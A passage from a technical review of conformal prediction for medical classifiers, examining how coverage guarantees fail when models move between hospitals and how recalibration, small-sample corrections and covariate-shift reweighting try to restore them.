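Severe disease made up about 5% of the APTOS training images and 18% of IDRiD, and it was the grade that the sets missed most. Its higher prevalence in IDRiD doesn't explain the whole loss of coverage, because with the simple score both networks covered only about 74% of the 371 IDRiD images that did not show severe disease. Some of the remaining shortfall could come from the mix of the other four grades, but the photographs probably differed too. IDRiD's come from a single type of camera at one clinic, while APTOS mixes images taken under varied conditions.

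The choice of score affected coverage considerably, which qualifies the earlier point that a more elaborate score doesn't prevent a loss. With EfficientNet-B0, coverage of severe disease was 43.1% with adaptive sets and 71.0% with the ordinal score, whose sets contained about a fifth of a grade more on average. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the severe grade lying between moderate and proliferative disease, so that an interval spreading out from a neighbouring grade tends to include it. The ordinal score didn't help with proliferative disease, which is at the end of the scale, where coverage was 68.8% compared with 70.6% for adaptive sets. The gain also depends on a natural order among the diagnoses, which skin lesions don't have.

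A separate experiment used a third network, a vision transformer, and Messidor-2, a geographically distant collection of 1,744 images. With a 90% target, adaptive sets covered 92.0% of the APTOS test images and 63.2% of Messidor-2. Severe disease was about as rare in Messidor-2 (4%) as in the training images (5%), and 58% of Messidor-2 images showed no disease, against 49% in training, so an increase in severe cases can't explain the loss of coverage. Changes in the images, the patients or the grading are more likely causes. The Messidor-2 grades came from a separate adjudication.

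Coverage also varied between training runs. Hasan and colleagues trained the transformer five times with the same procedure but different random starting points. The standard deviation of coverage across the five versions was 2.3 points on APTOS and 13.4 points on Messidor-2. Versions that look similar at the source hospital can therefore lose very different amounts of coverage elsewhere, so a single training run gives an unreliable estimate of the loss.

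Comparing the transformer's confidence with its accuracy would not have revealed the loss of coverage. The average gap between the two narrowed slightly, from 0.150 on APTOS to 0.137 on Messidor-2, while coverage fell by almost 29 points. A measure that penalizes low probabilities for the true grade roughly doubled. It tracks the nonconformity scores more closely, but it also requires true grades from the new site.

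### High coverage from sets that list nearly everything

Coverage can also stay high, or exceed its target, without being useful to a clinician. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested four vision-language models, which are networks trained to match pictures with text. These models classify a skin lesion by comparing its photograph with short descriptions of each diagnosis. The researchers calibrated on the HAM10000 skin-lesion collection with a 95% target and applied the resulting thresholds to two other collections. ISIC 2019 has seven diagnoses in this test. PAD-UFES-20 has five and contains ordinary clinical photographs instead of images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin.

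Akhtar and Tanveer mainly aimed to evaluate a new method, but their baseline was plain adaptive prediction sets with no correction. For comparison, the last column below adds the coverage of a set of randomly drawn labels with the same average size. That coverage equals the average set size divided by the number of diagnoses.

| Collection and model | Coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size | Coverage of random sets of that size |
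|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, BiomedCLIP | 91.2% | 19.5% | 5.23 of 7 | 75% |
| ISIC 2019, OpenAI CLIP | 100% | 100% | 7.00 of 7 | 100% |
| ISIC 2019, PubMedCLIP | 85.0% | 9.3% | 6.06 of 7 | 87% |
| ISIC 2019, MedSigLIP | 94.7% | 47.3% | 5.52 of 7 | 79% |
| PAD-UFES-20, BiomedCLIP | 81.0% | 61.9% | 3.58 of 5 | 72% |
| PAD-UFES-20, OpenAI CLIP | 98.4% | 93.9% | 4.88 of 5 | 98% |
| PAD-UFES-20, PubMedCLIP | 72.2% | 31.4% | 4.25 of 5 | 85% |
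| PAD-UFES-20, MedSigLIP | 97.2% | 92.1% | 4.89 of 5 | 98% |

OpenAI CLIP had perfect coverage on ISIC 2019 because its sets listed all seven diagnoses for essentially every patient. On PAD-UFES-20, CLIP and MedSigLIP both exceeded the 95% target with sets that only occasionally omitted a diagnosis, and their omissions were no better than chance at avoiding the correct one. PubMedCLIP's sets on PAD-UFES-20 held more than four of the five diagnoses on average but omitted the correct one for 28% of patients, compared with the 15% expected from random omission.

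MedSigLIP on ISIC 2019 is the most misleading row. Its overall coverage was 94.7%, so a hospital that checked only the average would conclude that the threshold still worked after the move. But for one diagnosis, the sets contained the correct answer less than half the time. Some of that gap may have existed before the move, since Mehrtens and colleagues found under-covered classes in the same skin collection with no shift. The worst-covered class also differed between models and wasn't always rare in the calibration data, so a developer can't reliably predict it from class counts alone.

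The ISIC 2019 figures may make the models look better than they are, because the collection includes HAM10000 alongside images from Barcelona and elsewhere. Unless the researchers removed the shared images, some of the patients counted as new were already in HAM10000.

Dermatology is also the most natural field for testing coverage across ethnic groups. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) measured coverage on ISIC 2019, whose patients are mostly white, and on a collection from the ASAN Medical Centre, whose patients are Asian. Observed coverage almost exactly matched expected coverage on both. But the study calibrated each collection on its own images, 1,488 from ISIC and 985 from ASAN, so this match is expected from the ranking argument. Testing coverage in a new population would mean applying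 the ISIC threshold to the ASAN photographs, using the six diagnoses that the collections share.

### Calibration data from 33 hospitals

A breast-density classifier trained and calibrated on mammograms from 33 sites missed its coverage targets by much more at a new hospital than on held-out mammograms from the original collection. Lu and colleagues built the classifier with parts of that collection, which contained 108,230 mammograms interpreted by 92 radiologists. They then tested it on 8,603 mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had not contributed training or calibration data. This held at targets of 85%, 90% and 95% and with several network designs. The prediction sets were also larger at the new hospital.

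Coverage can fall short at an individual hospital even when performance on the pooled data is good. A threshold set on data pooled from 33 sites fits their average, which may not resemble any single hospital. If the training, calibration and test sets all included mammograms from every site, the internal test could not show how much coverage varies between hospitals. A developer could roughly estimate that variation by leaving out whole hospitals in turn.

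The categories that received the largest sets also changed. In the original collection, the classifier returned its largest sets for the two middle categories, "scattered" and "heterogeneously dense", which human readers also find hard to separate. At the outside hospital, it returned its largest sets for "extremely dense" breasts, and far more sets for the two densest categories contained all four labels. Either the images of dense tissue or the radiologists' ratings of them differed between the two sites. The researchers presented these results as graphs, which show the pattern more clearly than its size.

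Lu and colleagues also found that prediction sets were larger for one type of scanner, which they call B, than for the others, and the difference was statistically significant. The sets were also larger for patients over 50, Hispanic patients and women with large breasts. Older age and larger breasts are known to be associated with lower breast density, but the researchers had no explanation for scanner B.

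The researchers calibrated each group separately, so this comparison shows how long the lists must be to reach 95% coverage in each group. They did not test an unadjusted threshold shared by all groups. If images from scanner B need longer lists, such a threshold would probably have left their coverage below the target.

### The kidney-disease collapse

The largest loss of coverage in these clinical studies was measured on the smallest sample. Coverage fell to 21–25% in Eniolade's test of five kidney-disease classifiers on 97 Boston patients, only 23 of whom had the disease. The records came from a free demonstration extract intended for software development and workshops.

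A measured coverage of 23.7% in 97 patients has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 33%. The interval excludes 90% coverage, but the sample is far too small to rank the five classifiers.

The classifiers themselves failed in Boston. In Vellore's test set, every classifier gave every patient with the disease a higher score than every patient without it. In Boston, a randomly chosen patient with the disease outscored a randomly chosen patient without it only 48% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance. No threshold can make such a classifier useful. A classifier with no information would do best by answering "no kidney disease" for everyone, which is right for 76.3% of the Boston patients. To reach 90% coverage, its prediction sets would have to list both answers for about 58% of patients.

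The collapse in coverage was easier to see with some classifiers than with others. The boosted-tree classifier returned an empty set for 51 of the 97 Boston patients (53%), compared with about 3% of patients in Vellore, and a clinic would notice that within a day or two. The logistic regression's failure was harder to see because it returned single labels in Boston, whereas it had sometimes returned two in Vellore.

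Even the figures from the source hospital are uncertain. Eniolade calibrated on 60 patients and tested on 61, and the logistic regression reached only 80.3% coverage there. He attributes this to the model's inaccurate probabilities, but the small number of patients is a likelier cause. The ranking argument doesn't require accurate probabilities, and with so few patients coverage can fall ten points short by chance.

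### Moves in which coverage held

Some thresholds still give close to their target coverage in a new setting, at least on average. In the study of 82 American hospitals, overall coverage in intensive care units that had supplied no data was within a percentage point of 90%, although one of the models had very low coverage of the patients who died. In the retinal study, the ResNet-50 network with the ordinal score and a 95% target covered 93.9% of the IDRiD images and 94.5% of the severe cases, but its prediction sets contained an average of three of the five grades.

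The most favourable result comes from a model that uses blood tests and body measurements instead of images. Zhang (2026), in *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting*, trained a boosted-tree model on health-examination records from two centres in Guangzhou, China, with 437 patients for calibration. The model was then tested on 412 patients from a third centre in the city, which had different laboratory instruments. At a 90% target, coverage was 91.3% and the sets held an average of 1.12 of the two possible labels, so most patients got a single label.

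That figure pools the 412 outside patients with 438 from the original centres, so it could hide lower coverage among the outside patients. The sets contained the correct diagnosis for about 776 of the 850 patients. Even if they did so for all 438 inside patients, they must have done so for about 338 of the 412 outside ones, so coverage outside was at least about 82%. A more realistic assumption is that coverage inside was 91.2%, its average when Zhang repeated the whole procedure on ten random splits of the original centres. Coverage outside would then be about 91% as well.

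Coverage was also similar across patient groups in the pooled data. It was 90.3% for people aged 60 or older, 92.1% for those under 40 and 90.6% for diabetics. The lists were slightly longer for older people and diabetics.

Very little differed at the third centre that could have pushed the scores past the threshold. All three centres belonged to the same municipal screening programme, fatty liver was about as common at the third (36.2%) as at the other two (38.6%), and the model ranked patients almost as well there. The result is encouraging for a hospital network that shares patients and diagnostic rules, but it is much weaker evidence about a move to another country.

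Zhang redrew the calibration set 1,000 times and reports that coverage never fell below 90%. This result calls for caution because, with 437 calibration patients, the formula for long-run coverage implies that close to half of all thresholds should give coverage slightly below 90%. Zhang attributes the result to tied scores, which push coverage up, but a model built from 800 trees shouldn't produce many ties. A test set that happened to be easy would reduce the number of low results but would be unlikely to eliminate them.

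## Recalibrating with labelled cases from the new site

The simplest repair is to keep the classifier and replace the threshold. The new hospital collects cases, establishes their true diagnoses, scores them with the classifier and takes the k-th smallest score as the new threshold, as the source site did. If these cases come from the same stream as the hospital's future patients, the ranking argument applies again and average coverage returns to the target. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the patients, the scanner or the labelling habits caused the loss of coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the coverage of their lymph-node classifier this way, and they recommend a new representative calibration set for each new domain.

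### Coverage returns, but accuracy doesn't

At the hospital with blurry photographs, the old threshold of 0.80 covered only 78% of patients. If 90% of the true-label scores there are at or below 0.93, raising the threshold to 0.93 restores 90% coverage, and a diagnosis then needs a probability of only 0.07 to enter the set. The patient with the ambiguous mole (naevus 0.55, melanoma 0.30, keratosis 0.15) used to get two diagnoses and now gets all three. The classifier's first choice is still naevus, and its first choices are right as often as before. Recalibration makes the sets longer so that fewer of them omit the correct diagnosis. If the classifier can no longer tell patients apart, as happened with the kidney-disease classifiers in Boston, the sets have to list nearly every diagnosis.

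Prediction sets stay small after recalibration when the classifier works well at the new site. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, coverage after recalibration was 94.6% against a 95% target, a shortfall well within chance variation. At that target, 6.4% of the sets listed two or more cell types, compared with none on the researchers' own test images.

A classifier of pancreatic tumours did much worse. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) used gene activity to separate two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They trained the classifier on 140 tumours and tested it on 150 from another collection. It still ranked the new tumours well, but coverage was 84.7% against a 95% target.

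With a larger calibration set from the original collection, containing 30 tumours of the rarer subtype instead of nine, coverage rose to 93.3% at the 95% target. It was only 82.0% at the 90% target and 76.7% at the 80% target, so a lack of source cases was not the main problem. Recalibrating on tumours from the second collection, without retraining, gave coverage of 98.4%, 97.3% and 89.3% at the 95%, 90% and 80% targets, averaged over 20 random splits. But at the 95% target, the prediction sets for about 61% of tumours contained both subtypes or neither, compared with only 7% at the 80% target. A person would have to decide those cases.

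The small number of local cases probably explains part of that 61%. Yasar and colleagues report 37 local calibration cases, "all of the minority class". Setting thresholds for two subtypes requires cases of both, so the 37 probably counts only the rarer subtype in a random half of the 150 tumours. With 37 cases, the 95% threshold is the largest of the 37 scores, so a single borderline tumour can raise it sharply. The labels were also uncertain, because they came from one published gene signature and a second published method disagreed with it on 44 of the 150 tumours. Local recalibration fits the prediction sets to the local labels, including the mistakes in them.

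### How far one threshold can miss

A hospital computes its new threshold once, so its actual coverage may end up above or below the 90% average. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the term "bad calibration event" for an unlucky draw of labelled cases that leaves coverage well below the target.

The chance of such a draw has an exact formula. Replace each true-label score with the share of future patients whose score is at or below it, so that a score which 90% of patients don't exceed becomes 0.90. For independently drawn patients, the converted scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier or the disease. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so the hospital's real coverage is the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers. Such a number follows the distribution

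coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Across calibration samples of n cases, coverage has a mean of k/(n + 1) and a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and about 1 point with 1,000.

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold score | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that real coverage is below 85% |
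|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46th | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181st | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | almost none |

Halving the spread in coverage takes four times as many calibration cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) tabulates the smallest calibration sets that keep coverage within a chosen distance of the target with a chosen probability. By the same reasoning, a hospital with a 90% target needs about 140 cases to be 95% sure that coverage will be within five percentage points of the target, and about 3,500 to be equally sure that it will be within one.

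Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this formula requires independent cases from one population. Exchangeability, a weaker condition, is enough to guarantee average coverage but not to determine the spread around it.

### Enough cases of each disease

The calculation so far covers all patients together. If a hospital calibrates separately for each disease, only cases of that disease count towards n. The threshold is finite only if the rank k doesn't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital must test 50 patients on average to find each case.

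| Target coverage | Fewest cases of the disease | Patients tested, on average, at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 450 |
| 95% | 19 | 950 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 49,950 |

These figures are averages, so 450 patients will include fewer than nine cases nearly half the time, and the hospital needs about 720 patients to be 95% sure of at least nine. Stopping at nine is also risky, because the threshold is then the largest of the nine scores and there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that real coverage among patients with the disease is below 80%. Reducing the standard deviation of coverage to 3 percentage points takes about 100 cases, or 5,000 patients.

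The 455 IDRiD retinal photographs that Hasan and colleagues used include only 22 with mild disease. If a clinic used half of the photographs to recalibrate each grade separately, it would have about 11 mild cases, which is enough for a 90% threshold but too few for a 95% one. A hospital can gather cases sooner by taking confirmed ones from its archive, but only if they resemble the cases it will see next. Using cases from an old scanner, or cases that doctors found at a late stage, would bring back the mismatch between the calibration data and new patients.

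### What the prostate study could promise

The prostate study by Olsson and colleagues set a 99.9% target, which requires 999 calibration biopsies per class, but it had only 471 benign and 366 cancerous ones. Under the standard formula, both thresholds would be infinite and all 794 biopsies in the first test would get both labels. In the study, however, 618 of them got a single correct label.

The likely explanation is the formula for the p-value. Many conformal programs compute a p-value for each candidate diagnosis and include the diagnosis if its p-value exceeds α, which is equivalent to using a threshold. In the definition that Angelopoulos and colleagues give,

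p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The smallest possible p-value for a benign label is 1/472, or 0.0021, so the program can never exclude the label at the 0.001 level. Olsson and colleagues describe their p-value as the proportion of observations with more extreme scores, and they don't mention adding one. That proportion is zero when the new score is higher than every calibration score, and at least 1/471 otherwise. Their rule therefore excludes a label only when its score is higher than the largest calibration score.

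This rule carries a weaker guarantee. Average coverage is 471/472 for benign biopsies and 366/367 for cancers, so the sets should omit the true label about once in 470 benign biopsies and once in 370 cancers, instead of once in 1,000. For the researchers' single calibration set, the Beta formula gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99.4% for benign biopsies and 99.2% for cancers.

In the test, the sets missed none of the 440 benign biopsies and one of the 354 cancers. That result fits an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and the weaker guarantee equally well. If the weaker guarantee were exactly right, a test of this size would show at most one miss about half the time. The researchers chose the 99.9% setting, but their calibration data support a guarantee of about 99.7%.

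The same substitution probably happened in the pancreatic study. Its original calibration set had nine tumours of the rarer subtype, too few for a finite 95% threshold, yet most prediction sets contained one label. Using the largest of nine scores as the threshold guarantees only 90% coverage on average. Part of the shortfall that Yasar and colleagues attribute to the new tumour collection may therefore have existed before the move.

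### The critique of small-sample guarantees

Articles on conformal prediction often advertise that its guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this claim misleads doctors. The guarantee applies to a hospital that recalibrates with new cases before each round of use, but in practice hospitals calibrate once or rarely because labelled cases are scarce.

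In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 10,000 small images of colon tissue to recognize nine tissue types. They calibrated it many times at a 90% target, using separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 other images, and measured the coverage that each threshold achieved. Average coverage was above 90% at every size. But with 10 images, 19% of the thresholds gave coverage below 85%. This problem persisted with 50 images and disappeared with 200.

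The Beta formula predicts this result almost exactly. With ten cases the threshold is the largest score, and the chance that the largest of ten numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is below 0.85 is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The experiment confirms that the mathematics describes a real medical classifier. The critique is about how people present and use the guarantee, and it is right, since the prostate and pancreatic studies both set targets that their case numbers couldn't support.

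For common diagnoses, the guarantee for a single calibration set can be useful even when the set isn't very large, although Kladny and colleagues argue otherwise. Their formula gives a 98.5% probability that coverage is at least 85% with 200 cases, and many hospitals could label that many in a few weeks. Their claim is much stronger for rare diseases, since finding 200 cases of a disease with 2% prevalence means testing about 10,000 patients. It also holds when coverage must be within one percentage point of the target.

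Nobody seems to have answered the critique directly, but a remedy exists. Kladny and colleagues exempt some related methods, such as risk-controlling prediction sets, from their argument. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version for ordinary split conformal prediction, in which the hospital chooses a stricter rank so that the chance of real coverage falling below the target is at most some δ, such as 5%. With 100 cases and a 90% target, this means using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises average coverage to 95% and makes the sets longer. With 1,000 cases, average coverage only has to rise to about 91.5%.

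The stricter rule also needs more cases before it gives a finite threshold. If the hospital uses the largest score among its n cases as the threshold, the chance that real coverage is below 1 − α is (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this chance to 5% takes 29 cases for a 90% target, 59 for 95% and 2,995 for 99.9%. At 2% prevalence, finding that many cases requires about 1,450, 2,950 and 150,000 patients.

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, turns this into a procedure called the Small-Sample Beta Correction, which picks the least strict rank that meets the user's α and δ. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give a similar guarantee for engineering problems, where data for one region of an aircraft can be as scarce as cases of a rare disease.

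Zwart adds an audit that hospitals could copy. After fixing the threshold, the user takes a second group of labelled cases, the audit set, and counts how often the prediction sets contain one label, several or none, and how often a single label is wrong. The calibration cases would give biased figures because the threshold was fitted to them. The audit is useful because two thresholds with the same coverage can lead to very different numbers of referrals to a doctor.

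### A thousand cells are not a thousand patients

Image collections make small samples look large. One slide can yield hundreds of cells, but they resemble each other, as the lymph-node patches did, so the hundredth cell adds much less information than the first. The standard correction divides the number of images by a design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of images per slide and ρ is the correlation between images from one slide. With 3,605 cells on 30 slides, m is about 120. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 7, so the 3,605 cells carry as much information as about 520 independent ones. If all cells on a slide behaved identically, they would carry as much as 30.

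He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PathoSafe*, measured the consequences for malaria microscopy with the same number of cells and slides. A small network labels single blood cells as infected or uninfected. The researchers degraded the images with noise, blur and colour changes, repaired them with a second network and computed an upper limit on the resulting error rate that should hold with 95% confidence. This limit applies to the error rate of single answers rather than the coverage of prediction sets, but it also assumes that cases are independent.

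Treating each cell as independent gave a limit of 5.4%, while treating each slide as one case gave 25.2%. The researchers then redivided the slides 200 times, keeping each slide's cells together. The cell-level limit held in 40 redivisions (20%), and the slide-level limit held in all 200.

The choice of unit also changed the conclusion. Without the repair step, the network's error rate was 23.9%, so the cell-level certificate seems to prove that the repair helps, but the valid certificate does not yet show this. He and colleagues estimate that 38 independent slides would be enough to settle the question. All 200 redivisions reused one pool of slides, so the 20% figure applies to this collection and could be higher or lower in another.

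The effect on a conformal threshold was milder. The same system refers cells that look unlike its training data, using a threshold meant to let 95% of ordinary cells through. Over the 200 redivisions, the share let through averaged 95.0%. It was below 95% in 98 of them, which is expected because a share centred on its target falls below it about half the time. The spread was wider than expected, however. The middle 95% of redivisions ranged from 93.2% to 96.5%, whereas calibration on 3,605 independent cells should give roughly 94.3% to 95.7%. Random variation in the test cells explains some of the difference, and clustering probably explains much of the rest.

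Clustering therefore mostly affects the spread of coverage and leaves the average roughly unchanged. A hospital that looks up its number of images in the earlier table will be too confident about its coverage. The table applies directly if the hospital uses one image per patient. Otherwise, the number of patients is the safer figure to look up. In the prostate study, the 837 calibration biopsies came from 123 men, about seven each, so even the 99.4% and 99.2% limits are somewhat optimistic.

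### Calibrating on similar recordings

Recalibration can go further and give each patient a separate threshold. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One task was to sort short stretches of recording into six types, including several abnormal discharges, eye movements and artefacts. For each new stretch, their method finds the calibration stretches with the most similar representations in the network and computes a threshold from those alone, giving closer matches more weight.

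With all the recordings shuffled together before the split, the personalized thresholds raised coverage from 53% to 87% at an 80% target, while the average set grew from 0.90 to 1.22 labels. This result may be too optimistic because shuffling puts stretches from the same patient into both the calibration set and the test set. The nearest neighbours of a new stretch may often be other stretches from the same person.

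The researchers also tested the methods without calibration data from the test patients. Every method then fell well short of the target on the six-type task, and results varied widely between training runs. The personalized sets were smaller than the standard ones, and Chatterjee and colleagues think the thresholds had become too tight. On an easier task, separating normal from abnormal recordings, the methods still fell short, but by less.

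The starting coverage of 53% is also hard to explain. Shuffled recordings are exchangeable, so by the ranking argument the standard method should have covered about 80% of them. Either the data split or the software must have differed from the description, and some of the 34-point gain may only have corrected that fault.

The method could still suit a ward that monitors the same patients for days and has experts label their early recordings, because later recordings would have close matches in the calibration set. The experiment provides no evidence that personalized thresholds restore coverage for a patient having a first EEG at a new hospital, who has no labelled recordings in that set.

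## Reweighting old cases when the new site has no labels

Recalibration needs confirmed diagnoses, which a new site may take months to collect, but unlabelled images and records are available from the first day. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed how to use them in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). In their method, *weighted conformal prediction*, the developer keeps the labelled cases from the source site and weights them so that together they resemble the new site's patients. Its guarantee of the target coverage on average requires that the chance of each diagnosis given the inputs be the same at both sites (covariate shift), and that every kind of patient at the new site also occur at the source site.

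### How the weights work

The weight of a case is its density ratio, w(x), which is how common the inputs x are at the new site divided by how common they are at the source site. In the earlier age example, two thirds of the source site's patients were under 60, but only one third of the new site's were. A younger patient gets a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, and an older one gets a weight of 2.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 cases, 66 younger and 33 older. Reweighting gives the younger cases a total weight of 33 and the older ones 66, which matches the new site's age mix. The old threshold covers 95% of younger cases and 80% of older ones, so its weighted coverage is (33 × 0.95 + 66 × 0.80)/99 = 85%, which is the coverage it would have at the new site. The developer raises the threshold until the weighted coverage is 90%.

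Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative, because the result depends heavily on a few cases. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

In the age example, weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set from 99 cases to 99²/(66 × 0.25 + 33 × 4) = 66.

Nobody can count how common a particular X-ray is, so developers estimate the weights with a second classifier. They train this *site classifier* on unlabelled inputs from both sites to give the probability p(x) that a patient comes from the new site. The estimated weight is the odds,

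w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

A patient with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 9. If one site supplied more patients than the other, all the weights are off by the same factor, which cancels in the next step.

For a new patient with inputs x, the threshold is the smallest score t for which

(total weight of calibration cases scoring at most t) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

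With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule. The term w(x) is the new patient's own weight. The patient's true score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the calibration cases' share of the total weight, including w(x), is below 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every diagnosis.

Reweighting can easily produce a prediction set that lists every diagnosis. Suppose 99 calibration cases have a total weight of 99, and the new patient belongs to a group 12 times as common at the new site as at the old one, so the patient's weight is 12. The patient then has 12/111 = 10.8% of the total weight, leaving 89.2% for the calibration cases. Because this is below the 90% coverage target, no finite threshold meets the target and the set includes every diagnosis. For a target coverage of 1 − α, this happens whenever the patient's weight exceeds α/(1 − α) times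 the total calibration weight. In this example, that limit is 11 for a 90% target and about 5 for a 95% target.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five inputs and a 90% target. They resampled the test data to create a shift with known weights, and repeated this over 5,000 random splits. The shift lowered the ordinary method's coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%. The true weights raised it to 90.8%, and weights estimated by logistic regression or a random forest raised it to 91.0%. With weighting, coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller. The test was favourable because it had few inputs and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

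### Transfers between intensive care units

Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, applied the method to eICU, a database of stays in American intensive care units. They computed 306 inputs per patient from 20 clinical variables and used them to predict death (16 hospitals), which of eight conditions a patient had (7 hospitals) and the remaining days in intensive care (15 hospitals). For each pair of hospitals, they trained and calibrated a model at one and applied it at the other with a coverage target of 90%, using only unlabelled inputs from the second hospital to compute the weights.

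| Task | Transfers below 90% coverage, unweighted | Transfers below 90% coverage, weighted | Average set size, unweighted | Average set size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 of 2 labels | 1.64 of 2 labels |
| Eight conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 of 8 | 6.81 of 8 |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Without weights, coverage on the death and length-of-stay tasks fell short of the 90% target by one point in some transfers and by as much as 30 points in others. The share of transfers below 90% overstates how badly the unweighted method did, because even a perfectly calibrated threshold would land slightly below its target in up to half of such tests. The weighted sets fell below 90% in 5% of transfers, so they usually covered more than 90% of patients.

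The weighted sets achieved their coverage by being large. Assuming no set for predicting death was empty, 64% of patients got both "dies" and "survives" with weights, compared with 31% without. Of the whole cohort, 8.4% died in hospital, so answering "survives" for everyone would have given about 92% coverage with one label per patient, while missing every death. Tuwani and Beam broke coverage down by ethnic group but not by outcome, so it is unclear how many deaths the larger sets covered. The weighted interval for the remaining stay was 34 days wide, although a typical stay lasted about two days.

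Tuwani and Beam conclude from the restored coverage that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals. The set sizes weaken this inference, because a set with both labels contains the right one whatever kind of shift occurred. On the death task, the weighted sets met the coverage target in five of six ethnic groups and the unweighted sets in one, but larger sets would have helped every group whatever the kind of shift. On the eight-condition task, the sets often included all eight conditions, and Tuwani and Beam suggest treating very large sets as a reason to abstain.

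### Why recognisable hospitals get long lists

Tuwani and Beam also measured how easily a classifier could tell which of two hospitals a patient came from. The mean AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for chance. They present this as evidence of covariate shift, but it also explains the large prediction sets.

Suppose the site classifier's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each hospital. An AUROC of 0.94 puts their centres 2.2 standard deviations apart, and the typical new-site patient then has a weight of about 11. With 100 calibration cases whose weights sum to 100, every patient with a weight above 11 gets every label, which is about half of the new site's patients. With 1,000 cases the share is about 15%, and with 10,000 it is about 2%.

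The smallest hospitals in the death task had just over 600 admissions, and 30% of them, about 180, went to calibration. With that few calibration cases, roughly 40% of new patients in this model would get both labels because of their own weight alone.

If the site classifier identifies every patient's hospital with certainty, the new patients' weights become infinite. In the wing-section test, the random forest gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. With these limits, a classifier that separates the hospitals perfectly gives each calibration case a weight of 1/99 and each new patient a weight of 99. At a 90% coverage target, the hospital would then need more than 88,000 calibration cases to exclude even one diagnosis.

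This is a serious problem for scanners, which leave a recognisable pattern of noise, sharpness or colour in every image. A site classifier trained on whole images can learn this pattern even if it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Almost every new image then gets a very large weight and a prediction set listing every diagnosis. A more accurate site classifier would make this worse. If no old image could have come from the new scanner, the true density ratio is infinite for the new images and the method's second condition fails.

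One way around this is to compute the weights from fewer variables. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that has patient data but no outcomes and, for privacy, discloses only the proportion of its patients with a sensitive yes-or-no trait. Another hospital that has labelled cases and records the trait can compute the weights from the two proportions alone. This works only if patients with the trait are statistically the same at both hospitals, and so are patients without it. A new scanner breaks that requirement, and weights based on age and sex would correct for differences in age and sex but not for the scanner's effect on the scores.

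In *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues used a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They aimed to produce intervals that contain the true volume of each part of the tumour 90% of the time. They trained the site classifier on 64 numbers summarising the network's internal representation of each scan, instead of on the scan itself. To create the shift, they raised the share of glioblastomas, an aggressive tumour type, from 30% to 82%. Coverage for the three tumour parts was 80–81% without weights and 86–89% with them. Weighting also widened the intervals, and for dead tissue their width doubled from 6.2 to 12.4 millilitres.

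Weights based only on the tumour type did slightly better, with coverage of 87–90%. The network's summary separated the two groups of scans more accurately than the tumour type did (81% against 70%), but many of the differences it captured were evidently irrelevant to the errors in volume. Lambert and colleagues say their method can handle only moderate shifts, because the weights diverge when the shift is large. Their experiment changed the mix of tumours, which is a much easier test than using a scanner the network has never seen.

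### When the weights change nothing

Weighting can also fail because the site classifier finds too little difference between the old and new cases. Yasar and colleagues applied weighting to their classifier of pancreatic tumour subtypes. At a 95% target, weighting left coverage on the second tumour collection unchanged at 84.7%. At an 80% target, it lowered coverage from 84.7% to 82.0%, and the share of tumours that did not get exactly one label rose from 0.7% to 12%.

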